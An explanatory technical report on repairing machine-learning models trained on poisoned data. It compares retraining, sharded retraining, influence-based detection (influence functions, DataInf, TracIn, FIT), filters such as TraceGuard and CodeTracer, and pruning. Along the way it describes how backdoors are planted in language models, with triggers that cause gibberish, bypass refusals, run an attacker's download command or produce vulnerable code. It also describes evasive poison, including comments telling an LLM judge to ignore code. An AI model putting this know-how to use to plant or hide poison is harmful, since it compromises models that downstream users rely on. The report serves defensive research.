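# Repairing a model trained on poisoned data: retraining, sharded retraining, influence-based removal, pruning and adversarial training compared

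## What poisoning does to a model and what a repair has to achieve

In a data poisoning attack, someone plants or alters examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker wants. The attacker needs no access to the model itself. Language models learn from text gathered across the public web, where anyone can post. Many companies then fine-tune them by training them again, for a shorter time, on a narrower dataset that may come from contractors or be downloaded from a stranger's page.

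Deleting the poisoned examples from the dataset after training does not change the model. To repair it, the owner can retrain it in whole or in part, reverse what it learned from those examples, remove the parts of the network that produce the poisoned behaviour, or train it to resist the attack.

### How a few examples change a model

A neural network is a long list of numbers, its parameters, that turn an input (an image, a stretch of text) into an output (a label, the next word). Training sets these numbers by gradient descent. The training program takes a small batch of examples and scores how wrong the network's outputs are; this score is the loss. It then computes the gradient, which gives for each parameter how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. Finally it moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

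new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × average gradient over the batch

The program repeats this for thousands or millions of batches, and every example contributes to a step. Poisoned examples can have an outsized effect because they all shift the weights in the same direction, often towards a link that nothing in the clean data contradicts. If a nonsense phrase occurs only in the planted documents, no clean document produces a gradient that weakens the link between that phrase and what the planted documents pair it with.

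Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits, including 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that carried a white corner patch and the false label 7. The rest of the data was correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. When the researchers put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. They explain that the shapes 0 to 4 and the patch always appeared together in the first dataset, so the network could learn to predict 7 from the shapes. Once the clean images were added, only the patch predicted that label. A suspicious batch of data may therefore look harmless when tested alone but still plant a working attack when mixed with other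 data. However, in a related experiment with language models, the same researchers found that the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples.

Deleting the poisoned data does not repair a trained model, because the poison has already changed the model's parameters through the gradient steps. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* with an unusually simple poison, random noise added to a few training inputs. The noise contained no pattern to learn and barely affected the model's performance, yet they could detect its trace in the trained model. Even an owner who had logged every poisoned step could not simply subtract those steps, because every later gradient was computed at parameters the poison had already shifted, which changed the updates from clean examples too.

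Further training on clean data weakens some attacks. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) taught a 6.9-billion-parameter language model to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The behaviour faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches. Because they compared only three such mixtures, they drew no conclusion about what made one backdoor last longer than another.

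### Four kinds of attack

The crudest aim of poisoning is to make the model worse at everything. Pawelczyk and colleagues used an attack of this kind on image classifiers. The attacker first chooses parameters that give low accuracy, then computes small changes to some training images so that the gradient over the whole dataset is zero at those parameters. If training reaches them, it stops making progress because a zero gradient produces no further update.

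A targeted attack changes a model's output on one chosen input. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a particular photograph of a truck as a frog. The attacker adds faint perturbations to a small share of the training images and leaves their labels correct. The attacker chooses the perturbations so that training on these images moves the parameters in roughly the same direction as training on the truck photograph labeled "frog" would. Accuracy on other photographs barely changes, so an ordinary test set won't reveal the attack.

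In a backdoor attack, the model misbehaves only when the input contains a trigger, a particular pattern such as the white patch on the digits. In a well-studied case for language models, the model produces gibberish after a planted phrase but writes normally on every prompt without it.

The last kind of poisoning shifts the model's behaviour in general and has no trigger, so methods that search for one have nothing to find. In *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions* (2024), the attack replaced some of the summaries in a training set with versions of the opposite sentiment, so that a favourable article came with an unfavourable summary. Poisoning 5% of the data changed the three tested models slightly, while poisoning 30% heavily skewed the output of all three. The models also copied more sentences from the article instead of summarising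 it in their own words, although the attack was not designed to cause this. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, added two subtler versions, one that alters a single fact in each poisoned summary and one that skews how the summaries portray demographic groups.

### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Researchers used to describe the strength of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data. Large models therefore seemed fairly safe, because even 0.1% of a very large corpus is more text than most attackers could plant. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest test of this assumption.

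They trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, so the largest received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes with half and double the clean text, and used three random seeds for every configuration, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 randomly drawn tokens.

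The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable each successive token is, and it is high for gibberish. An increase of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

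Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, an incomplete clean-up may achieve very little. An owner who removes 99% of 25,000 planted documents still has 250 left, and retraining on the remaining data could plant the gibberish backdoor again.

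It is less certain how far the result extends. The pretraining experiments tested a gibberish backdoor and, in shorter runs that resumed from an existing model, the switch into German. No model exceeded 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Anthropic wrote in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviours such as writing vulnerable code, which earlier research had found harder to plant.

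Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters so that a trigger in the prompt would make them issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. They then put each model through a full course of clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned and file paths containing a company's name as the trigger, the finished 4-billion-parameter model issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, against 13.1% for the smallest model. A rare string of symbols was a much less effective trigger, with a rate of 10.5% for the largest model. When they cut the poison for that trigger to 2,500 documents, the rate dropped to 1.4%, though this result comes from a single training run.

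Here, ten times as many documents as the 250 that compromised every model in the 2025 study had only a faint effect. This does not refute the earlier finding, because the behaviour was harder to learn and the models had gone through clean training between poisoning and testing. Hu and colleagues also kept the corpus the same size as they reduced the number of poisoned documents, so the poisoned share fell too, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of number from that of share.

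Larger models kept less of the planted behaviour in one study of a trigger-free attack. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over its rival, using pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. After clean instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference and the 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite, with the larger models retaining the poisoned behaviour after later training. The two studies differ in behaviour, model size and later training, and nobody has yet shown which difference explains the opposite results.

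Graf and colleagues also estimated how hard it is to get poison into a corpus. About 3.4% of the web pages they sampled had comment sections, 71.9% of simulated comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives roughly 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, an attacker would have to post on between 100,000 and a million pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting.

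When an attack lowers a model's overall quality, the damage depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) compared poisoned language models with clean ones of the same architecture and training schedule. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, followed a power law, Δ ≈ C·εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned fraction of the training tokens and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. Under such a law, retraining with half the poison removed divides the damage by 2ᵃ, so even a partial clean-up helps. A partial clean-up does not bring the same gradual improvement against a backdoor that needs only a small fixed number of documents.

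Fine-tuning sets are small enough that very few examples can do harm. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the training set had 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Altering 90 of those 4,500 (2%) made the model comply with over 90% of harmful prompts that contained the trigger. Digital Trends reported a demonstration in which the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear used ten examples to make an open-weight model write exploitable code, in about an hour and for under $100.

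### How to judge a repair

This report uses two terms from research on machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular training data from a trained model. The forget set is the training examples whose influence the owner wants to remove, here the poisoned ones, and the retain set is all the others. A good repair leaves a model that behaves as though it had been trained only on the retain set. Four quantities describe how close a repair comes to this and the trade-offs involved.

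The first test of a repair is how much of the poisoned behaviour it removes. Researchers measure this with the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the model shows the behaviour the attacker intended. Suppose an owner tries 200 inputs that contain the trigger and the model shows the intended behaviour on 160 of them, an attack success rate of 80%. After the repair it does so on 24, so the rate falls to 12%. The recovery rate is the share of the poisoned behaviour that the repair removed, here 136 of 160 cases, or 85%.

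Another study might report a different recovery rate for the same repair by excluding errors that a never-poisoned twin, a model trained the same way on clean data, also makes. If the twin gets 4 of those 200 inputs wrong in the same way, only 156 errors are attributed to the attack, and the recovery rate becomes 87%. Thota and Nilizadeh divide the number of poisoned samples recovered by the total number of poisoned samples, and call a sample recovered when the model no longer shows the attack's behaviour on fresh documents of the same kind. Recovery rates from different studies are therefore comparable only when the definitions match. Attack success rates also depend on how success is counted. Hu and colleagues counted the best of 32 attempts, which gives a higher figure than counting one.

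Clean performance is the model's score on ordinary inputs. Comparing it before and after a repair shows whether the repair damaged the model. Attack success rate alone can't show this, because a network that outputs nothing has a rate of zero. Researchers measure clean performance by accuracy for a classifier, by benchmark scores for a general language model, and for summaries usually by ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference written by a person. A good clean score is not evidence that the poison is gone. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the unpoisoned one averaged 58.3%.

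Failure on the forget set is not a reliable sign of a successful repair either. Pawelczyk and colleagues point out that a model retrained without any pictures of cats should fail on cats, but one retrained without a random handful of ordinary images should still classify those images well. A low score can also come from general damage to the model, while the poison still influences it.

The third quantity is compute. Souly and colleagues would have had to process about 260 billion tokens again to retrain the 13-billion-parameter model from scratch without its 420,000 poisoned tokens. Repeating a fine-tuning run on a few thousand examples takes far less compute.

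Finally, storage is easy to overlook because some remedies rely on material that the owner must have saved before anyone suspected an attack. This material can include the training data, a record of where each example went, or checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of a 13-billion-parameter model takes 26 gigabytes. The repair may need more space while it runs, for instance to hold gradients for individual examples.

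### The five remedies

1. Retraining from scratch runs the whole training again on the retain set, and needs the forget set, the rest of the data and the original training recipe.
2. Sharded retraining divides the data beforehand into separate parts (shards), trains one model on each and later retrains only the models whose shards held poison, so it needs the forget set, a record of which shard each example went into and an owner who planned for it before the first training run.
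3. Influence-based removal estimates which examples drove the bad behaviour and then adjusts the finished model to reverse what it learned from them, for which it needs the parameters, the suspect examples and some trusted clean data.
4. Pruning removes or weakens the parts of the network that carry the poisoned behaviour, and needs the parameters and usually a small clean dataset, but no list of poisoned examples.
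5. Adversarial training trains the model on inputs altered to be as misleading as possible within a set limit, and needs the training data and a choice of that limit, again without knowing which examples are bad; *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (2023) describes it as a strong defence against untargeted poisoning.

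## Finding the poisoned examples with influence scores

Retraining, sharded retraining and influence-based removal all need a forget set, but the owner of a poisoned model rarely starts with one. More often the owner has a symptom, such as a report that a coding assistant suggested unsafe code, and a large training set that contains the cause somewhere. Influence scores can narrow the search by estimating how much each training example changed the model's loss on a given test example. To trace an attack, the owner uses the input that led to the bad output as the test example and treats that output as the correct answer. A low loss then means the model readily produces the bad output, so the training examples that lowered the loss the most are the suspects.

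The owner could measure influence directly by removing one example, retraining the model and comparing the loss before and after. For 80,000 examples, this would take 80,000 training runs. Influence functions estimate the change in loss from the finished model alone. A later method, TracIn, estimates each example's effect from checkpoints saved during training.

### Influence functions and DataInf

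Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics to modern machine learning. They asked how the trained parameters would move if one training example counted slightly more, and how that movement would change the loss on a test example. Their formula is:

influence(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example and ∇L(z) is the gradient of its loss at the trained parameters. The Hessian, H, is a square table with one entry for each pair of parameters, giving how fast the gradient for one changes as the other moves, averaged over the training data. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse of H gives the shift in the trained parameters, apart from the minus sign. The dot product with the test example's gradient, which multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results, then converts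 this shift into a change in the test loss.

A poisoned example should get a large negative score, because giving it more weight would lower the loss on the attacker's output. The owner multiplies the score by −1/n to estimate how removing z from a training set of n examples would change that loss.

The Hessian accounts for how the rest of the training data limits the change in the parameters, which Koh and Liang describe as "resistance". One example cannot move the parameters far in a direction that would raise the loss on many other examples, but the same gradient moves them much further if the change affects the loss on only a few. A rare trigger probably meets little resistance, since almost no clean example contains it.

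The Hessian also makes the formula hard to compute for large models. A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries, and building and inverting it takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. For 7 billion parameters, the Hessian alone would fill about 98 exabytes at two bytes per entry. Koh and Liang avoid storing it by computing only its products with single vectors, each of which takes about as long as computing a gradient. They repeat such products to approximate H⁻¹∇L(z_test) once for each test example, then take its dot product with every training example's gradient.

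The derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Neural networks generally meet neither condition. Koh and Liang checked the estimates against retraining on images of handwritten digits. For logistic regression, a simple model that meets both conditions, the predicted changes for the 500 most influential examples closely matched the measured ones. Koh and Liang argue that the scores remain informative for neural networks, although the theory does not guarantee this.

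Even with these savings, the repeated Hessian products are slow and sometimes fail to settle on an answer in large models. DataInf, which Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, proposed for large language and image-generation models, replaces them with a formula that needs no repetition. It makes three changes:

1. It replaces the Hessian with a table built from first-order gradients, by multiplying each example's gradient with itself and averaging over the examples. This works for the loss that language models normally use, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer.
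2. It treats each layer of the network separately and adds a small constant to the diagonal of each layer's table, so that the table has an inverse.
3. It inverts each example's table first and averages afterwards, where the correct order is to average first and then invert.

The third change introduces an error, because the average of several inverses generally differs from the inverse of the average. For 1 and 3, the inverse of the average is 0.5, but the average of the inverses is about 0.67. The benefit is that the inverse of a single example's table has a simple closed form, which reduces the whole calculation to dot products between gradients. Kwon and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error, and this bound grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer. They therefore recommend DataInf for models fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains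 small added matrices.

In a test on a sentence-pair dataset, DataInf computed 4,500 scores in 13 seconds, compared with 70 seconds for LiSSA, an earlier iterative method, and 11,279 seconds for the exact layer-by-layer calculation. Both faster methods lost some accuracy. On another dataset, with the smallest LoRA matrices, DataInf's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the exact ones (1 would be perfect agreement), while LiSSA's had 0.45. These figures come from RoBERTa-large, a fairly small language model that Kwon and colleagues chose because the exact scores took too much computation on larger ones.

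### TracIn

TracIn needs no Hessian. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from what happens to the test loss in one step of gradient descent. For a single training example z and a learning rate η, that step is w_new = w − η∇L(w, z). If the step is small, the change in the loss on a test example z′ is approximately the test gradient multiplied by the change in the parameters. Substituting the update gives:

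L(w, z′) − L(w_new, z′) ≈ η ∇L(w, z) · ∇L(w, z′)

The left side is how much the step lowered the test loss. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and training on z helped the model produce the test output. Adding up this quantity over every step that used z gives the example's total influence. The sign convention is the reverse of Koh and Liang's, so here a poisoned example should have a large positive score.

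Training on one example at a time would be far too slow in practice, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out, so Garima and colleagues handle a batch of b examples by crediting each with its own dot product divided by b. An exact account would also need the parameters at every step, which nobody stores. Their practical version uses only the saved checkpoints and evaluates every training example at each of them:

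score(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(wᵢ, z) · ∇L(wᵢ, z′)

where wᵢ is the i-th checkpoint and ηᵢ the learning rate around that time.

A toy model with two parameters shows the calculation. The first parameter responds to a trigger and the second to ordinary content. The owner saved two checkpoints, with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.05. The test example is a triggered input paired with the attacker's output, and its gradient is (4, 1) at the first checkpoint and (1, 1) at the second. The three training examples are a poisoned one, an ordinary clean one, and a hard clean one that the model never learns.

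| Training example | Gradient at checkpoint 1 | Contribution | Gradient at checkpoint 2 | Contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | (3, 0) | 0.1 × 12 = 1.20 | (0.2, 0) | 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 | 1.21 |
| Ordinary clean | (0, 2) | 0.1 × 2 = 0.20 | (0, 0.4) | 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Hard clean | (−1, 3) | 0.1 × (−1) = −0.10 | (−1, 3) | 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 | 0.00 |

The poisoned example scores highest by a wide margin, but almost all of its score comes from the first checkpoint. By the second, the model has learned the attack, so the loss on the poisoned example and its gradient are both close to zero. An owner who kept only the second checkpoint would rank the hard clean example first and the poisoned one last.

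The choice of checkpoints therefore affects how accurate the scores are. Garima and colleagues recommend taking checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, and avoiding the start of training, which is unstable, and the end, when gradients are tiny. In their experiments on handwritten digits, one checkpoint from the middle of training gave scores closer to the step-by-step calculation than the final checkpoint did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, also warns that relying on selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

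Garima and colleagues tested TracIn by changing 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs, and trying to find the wrong ones. They ranked the photographs by how much each one influenced its own loss. The top 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, while the top 20% from influence functions contained less than half. Someone checking TracIn's top 20% by hand would still have to look through 10,000 photographs, at least half of them correctly labeled.

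Leaving out the Hessian can also reduce accuracy. Kwon and colleagues compared DataInf with plain gradient dot products on the finished model, which amounts to TracIn with one checkpoint. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-chat on ten types of maths problem, with 90 training examples of each type. For every test problem, they counted how many of the 90 training examples that each method ranked most helpful were of the same type as the test problem. The share was over 99% for DataInf and 26% for the dot products. When the task was to transform sentences, both methods scored above 98%. On images of 31 different subjects, DataInf scored only 32%.

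It is easier to test whether influence scores find training examples of the same type than whether they find the examples that caused an output, and these may be different examples. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have few quantitative ways to evaluate influence scores, and that their own evaluation relied on stand-ins like the same-type test.

### What the scores cost for a 7-billion-parameter model

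A gradient contains one number per parameter, so the gradient of a single training example takes as much space as the whole model. The table below assumes 10,000 fine-tuning examples, five checkpoints and two bytes per number.

| What the owner stores | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 7 billion × 2 bytes | 14 GB |
| Five checkpoints | 5 × 14 GB | 70 GB |
| One example's gradient at one checkpoint | 7 billion × 2 bytes | 14 GB |
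| All gradients | 10,000 × 5 × 14 GB | 700 TB |
| All gradients, each compressed to 1,472 numbers | 10,000 × 5 × 1,472 × 2 bytes | 147 MB |

The checkpoints take up only 70 GB, but the owner must have kept them. The owner does not have to store the 700 TB, because a program can compute each training gradient, take its dot product with the test gradient and discard it. However, the program would have to compute all 50,000 training gradients again for the next suspicious output.

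Computing 50,000 gradients takes about as much computing time as five more passes over the fine-tuning data. That is practical for a small fine-tuning run but not for pretraining. If a pretraining run reads each document once, scoring every document at just one checkpoint takes roughly as much computing time as the entire run. Finding the forget set would then take as much time as retraining without it, unless the owner can first narrow down the candidates by other means.

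Garima and colleagues describe two shortcuts. The first uses only the last layer's gradients, which ignores an example's effect on earlier layers. The second applies to fully connected layers, in which every input feeds every output. The gradient for such a layer is the product of two short vectors, so the dot product of two gradients can be computed from two much smaller dot products.

The second shortcut is random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. On average, the dot product of two shortened gradients equals the original dot product, but shorter lists give more random error. A test on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs, used both shortcuts and stored 1,472 numbers for each gradient at three checkpoints. At two bytes per number, the whole collection takes about 11 GB. The 147 MB in the table assumes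 the same list length for the 7-billion-parameter model, but a list that short might be too noisy for a network of that size.

LoRA also reduces the storage needed, because only the gradients of the added matrices have to be stored. If those matrices contain 10 million parameters, each gradient takes 20 MB, and all 50,000 take 1 TB.

### Why poisoned examples can score low

Detecting poisoned examples with influence scores assumes that their scores are unusually high. Thota and Nilizadeh base their defence for summarization models on this assumption. They argue that a planted pair of article and summary contradicts the clean data and so requires large changes to the parameters. They compute DataInf scores against 1,000 clean documents, average them for each training pair and select the pairs with the largest absolute values. They then check these pairs for signs of an attack, such as a summary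 with the wrong sentiment, toxic language or a claim that contradicts the article. Computing the scores took less than an hour on one graphics processor for models with 400 million parameters.

Averaging influence scores over clean documents works for the attacks studied, which distort ordinary summaries. It works much less well for a backdoor, because the poisoned examples may have little influence on inputs without the trigger. The owner would have to compute the scores on an input that contains the trigger.

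Thota and Nilizadeh also suggest that an owner without trusted data could build a clean validation set from the training examples with the lowest influence. This assumes that low-influence examples are clean, which is still unproven, and an attacker who designs poison with moderate scores could get some into the trusted set. When they tested such poison along with other evasive attacks, their defence recovered somewhat less of the model's original behaviour.

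Poison can score low even if the attacker doesn't try to hide it. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, found that the standard estimators give lower scores to examples on which the model has a low loss. The model fits a successful poisoned example confidently, so the example has a small gradient and therefore a small score. The toy example above has this problem at its second checkpoint.

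To demonstrate the penalty for low loss, Hammoudeh and Lowd trained a classifier to separate frogs from a second class made up of airplanes and handwritten zeros. The training set contained 10,000 photographs and only 150 zeros. When the test image was a zero, those 150 zeros should have ranked as the most influential, but existing estimators consistently failed to rank them highly. Hammoudeh and Lowd's correction, renormalisation, removes the penalty. It improved the ranking by a factor of up to 25 on a standard measure of how highly the right examples rank. Dividing each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts, has a similar effect in the toy example. At the second checkpoint, the hard clean example then falls from first place to last, and the poisoned example ties for first with the ordinary clean one.

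Hammoudeh and Lowd also consider the case where an owner suspects an attack but does not know which input it targets. Their procedure, FIT, computes renormalised scores for each input the owner is worried about and compares their distributions. Many training examples influence an ordinary input weakly and few influence it strongly, while a targeted input has an unusual number of very strong influences. FIT flags such an input and removes the training examples with exceptional influence on it.

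In some experiments, the renormalised scores identified all the poisoned examples without flagging any clean ones. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested attacks on image, text and speech models, including an attack optimised to evade their method. For a backdoor, finding one triggered input was enough to disable the attack on almost all other triggered inputs. FIT needs no clean validation data, but it can only find a target among the inputs the owner chose to examine.

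Poisoned examples often work as a group, but Koh and Liang's formula estimates the effect of removing a single example. As Garima and colleagues note, deleting one of several near-copies may change nothing even if the copies together have a large influence. An attacker who plants 250 documents with the same trigger creates this situation. TracIn is less vulnerable because it scores each copy by its own contribution during training.

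Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reason in *TraceGuard* that an attacker can make each poisoned example look normal, but that a small set of them must still push the model in the same direction for the attack to work. Their filter looks for signs of this joint effect in collections of paired images and text before anyone trains a model on them. It uses existing image and text encoders, which turn each item into a list of numbers, to find each pair's nearest neighbours. Pairs are suspicious if, for instance, similar images have dissimilar captions, or if deleting a frequently repeated phrase makes a caption fit its neighbours better. The filter ranks the pairs on six such measures and removes those that rank near the top on several.

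Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. In 13 of the 19, Li and colleagues' measure of the attack's success was at most 1% after training on the remaining pairs. The filter failed against some attacks they designed with full knowledge of it, and it also removed clean pairs from collections that contained no poison.

### Searching by meaning with CodeTracer

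Before these filters, Shan and colleagues (2022) proposed Poison Forensics, a method for tracing poison after an attack. It groups the training examples by their estimated effect on the model and rules out the groups unconnected to the reported misbehaviour. Repeating this should leave only the examples responsible.

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, tested Poison Forensics on poisoned code-completion models. It missed between 17% and 89% of the planted files, depending on the attack. They attribute this to the backdoored code resembling ordinary code too closely to form a separate group. Their results are weaker evidence of how well Poison Forensics works on image classifiers and other kinds of models.

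Gao and colleagues propose CodeTracer, which uses no gradients at all. They argue that companies rarely keep gradients from training, while the fine-tuning data and the user's report of the bad completion are still available. The search has three steps:

1. A language model, by default GPT-4.1, reads the prompt and the unsafe completion and writes a structured description of the flaw. This includes the type of vulnerability, a simplified template of the code and ways in which an attacker might disguise it.
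2. A code encoder compares the unsafe snippet with each function in the training files and keeps the 500 files with the closest match. Comparing functions rather than whole files stops the rest of a long file from diluting the match.
3. The language model compares each of the 500 files with the description and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

The main test used 80,000 clean Python files and 20 planted ones, or 140 for one attack that needs several variants of each file. Gao and colleagues tried eight attacks on three vulnerabilities, such as code that skips the security check on a web connection. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files. A case took 47 seconds on average and cost $0.33. After Gao and colleagues removed the files CodeTracer flagged, the attack success rate fell from between 17% and 89% to 3% or less.

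CodeTracer wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 clean files per attack. Gao and colleagues report this as a false positive rate of 0.00 because there were 80,000 clean files. But for the attacks with 20 planted files, more than half of the flagged files were clean, and in the worst case more than three quarters were.

Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* raises the related concern that the three unsafe patterns are common in ordinary code, so a low false positive rate is meaningful only if the clean files include enough code that resembles the poison. It also notes that GPT-4.1 both writes the description and judges the candidates, and that some of the rival methods came from the same research group. Gao and colleagues got similar error rates when they replaced GPT-4.1 with other models, including an open-weight Llama model, which partly addresses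 the concern about GPT-4.1.

CodeTracer also missed few files when attacked directly. Padding the malicious functions with irrelevant code raised the share of missed files to 5%, and adding comments that instructed the language model to ignore the surrounding code raised it to 2%.

CodeTracer's main limitation is that it searches by resemblance, so it finds training files that look like the bad output whether or not they caused it. A careless programmer's unsafe file matches as well as an attacker's. The method suits backdoors in code because the planted files usually contain the flaw that the model later reproduces. It would help little against the truck-and-frog attack described earlier, because the altered photographs look normal and have correct labels. CodeTracer also depends on honest reports, since an attacker could submit an invented completion to get useful files removed.

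### What missed poison and false alarms do to the repair

Gao and colleagues found that an incomplete clean-up can leave a backdoor working. In one attack on code that renders web pages, Poison Forensics missed 17% of the planted files, or three to four out of 20. After the researchers removed the files it had found, the attack still succeeded 20% of the time, down from 65%. CodeTracer missed 1% of the files in the same attack, and removing the ones it found cut the success rate to 1%.

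The harm from false alarms depends on the remedy. It is often slight for retraining, because 72 clean files out of 80,000 is less than 0.1% of the data. A filter that discards 5.4% of the clean examples could do more harm, especially if it tends to remove rare but valid ones.

False alarms can greatly reduce the computation that sharded retraining saves. Suppose the owner has split the data into 20 shards and all the poison is in one of them. If a detector also flags 50 clean examples scattered at random, about 18 of the 20 shards will contain at least one flagged example, and an owner who acts on every flag will have to retrain the models for all of those shards.

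Gradient ascent unlearning carries a different risk. It raises the model's loss on the forget set, so the model learns to get every clean example in that set wrong.

Hammoudeh and Lowd observe that methods which remove suspicious data share the problem of setting a threshold. A strict threshold removes too little poison to stop the attack, while a loose one discards too much clean data. An owner who plans to retrain from scratch can usually tolerate a looser threshold. Before gradient ascent, it is safer to have a person check the flagged examples. That is practical for the 45 to 92 files that CodeTracer flags in a typical case, but hardly for the 54,000 clean pairs that would be wrongly flagged in a collection of a million at a 5.4% error rate.

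## Retraining from scratch on the cleaned data

An owner who has settled on a forget set can delete those examples and train the model again. This usually takes more computation than any other remedy, and many of the others try to imitate its result. The procedure has five steps:

1. Remove the forget set from the training data, along with any copies of it and any later data that the poisoned model helped to produce, such as synthetic text or automatic labels.
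2. Load parameters that no poisoned example has influenced. These can be fresh random numbers, or a checkpoint that the owner saved before the first poisoned example entered training.
3. Reset the optimizer, the part of the training program that turns gradients into steps, or load the copy saved with the clean checkpoint. Common optimizers keep running averages of past gradients, which could carry the poison's influence into the new run.
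4. Repeat the original training on the retain set.
5. Test the new model's attack success rate and clean performance before putting it into use.

The owner doesn't have to know how the attack works, or even whether it has a trigger. But someone who has only the finished model cannot retrain it. Thota and Nilizadeh describe a case where an attacker publishes a poisoned model that scores normally on benchmarks, and whoever downloads it gets neither the training data nor a record of the training.

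### What retraining guarantees

Training involves random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so the same data can produce many different models. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of methods for making models forget, therefore define unlearning through probabilities. For any set S of possible parameter values, they require:

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[model trained on the retain set in S] + ζ

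The same inequality must also hold with the two probabilities swapped. ε and ζ set how far the probabilities may differ. If both are zero, the probabilities are equal and the unlearning is exact. Retraining from random parameters meets this standard automatically because it consists of training on the retain set.

Retraining guarantees a model free of the attack only if the forget set contains all the poison. If an attacker planted 500 examples and the owner found 400, the retrained model still learns from the other 100. Retraining has exactly unlearned the 400, but the attack may work as well as before.

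Researchers who planted the poison themselves know where all of it is, so they can train the same model without it and use the result as the best that a repair could achieve. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) uses such a model to evaluate a repair for image classifiers. An owner dealing with a real attack cannot be sure of having that reference model.

### When the owner finds only part of the poison

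Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, measured how well retraining works when the forget set is incomplete. They poisoned CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is the same size but has 100 classes instead of ten. They turned a few pixels white in the bottom-right corner of 500 images (1%) in each dataset and changed the labels of those images to class zero. Classifiers trained on this data misclassified new images that had the white pixels.

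The researchers gave each repair method a random sample of the 500 poisoned images, from 10% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and averaged the results over three random seeds. They scored the repaired models by how often they assigned new images with the trigger to their true class. This is stricter than attack success rate, because a model that labels a triggered truck as a horse, when horse isn't the attacker's target class, is still wrong even though the attack failed.

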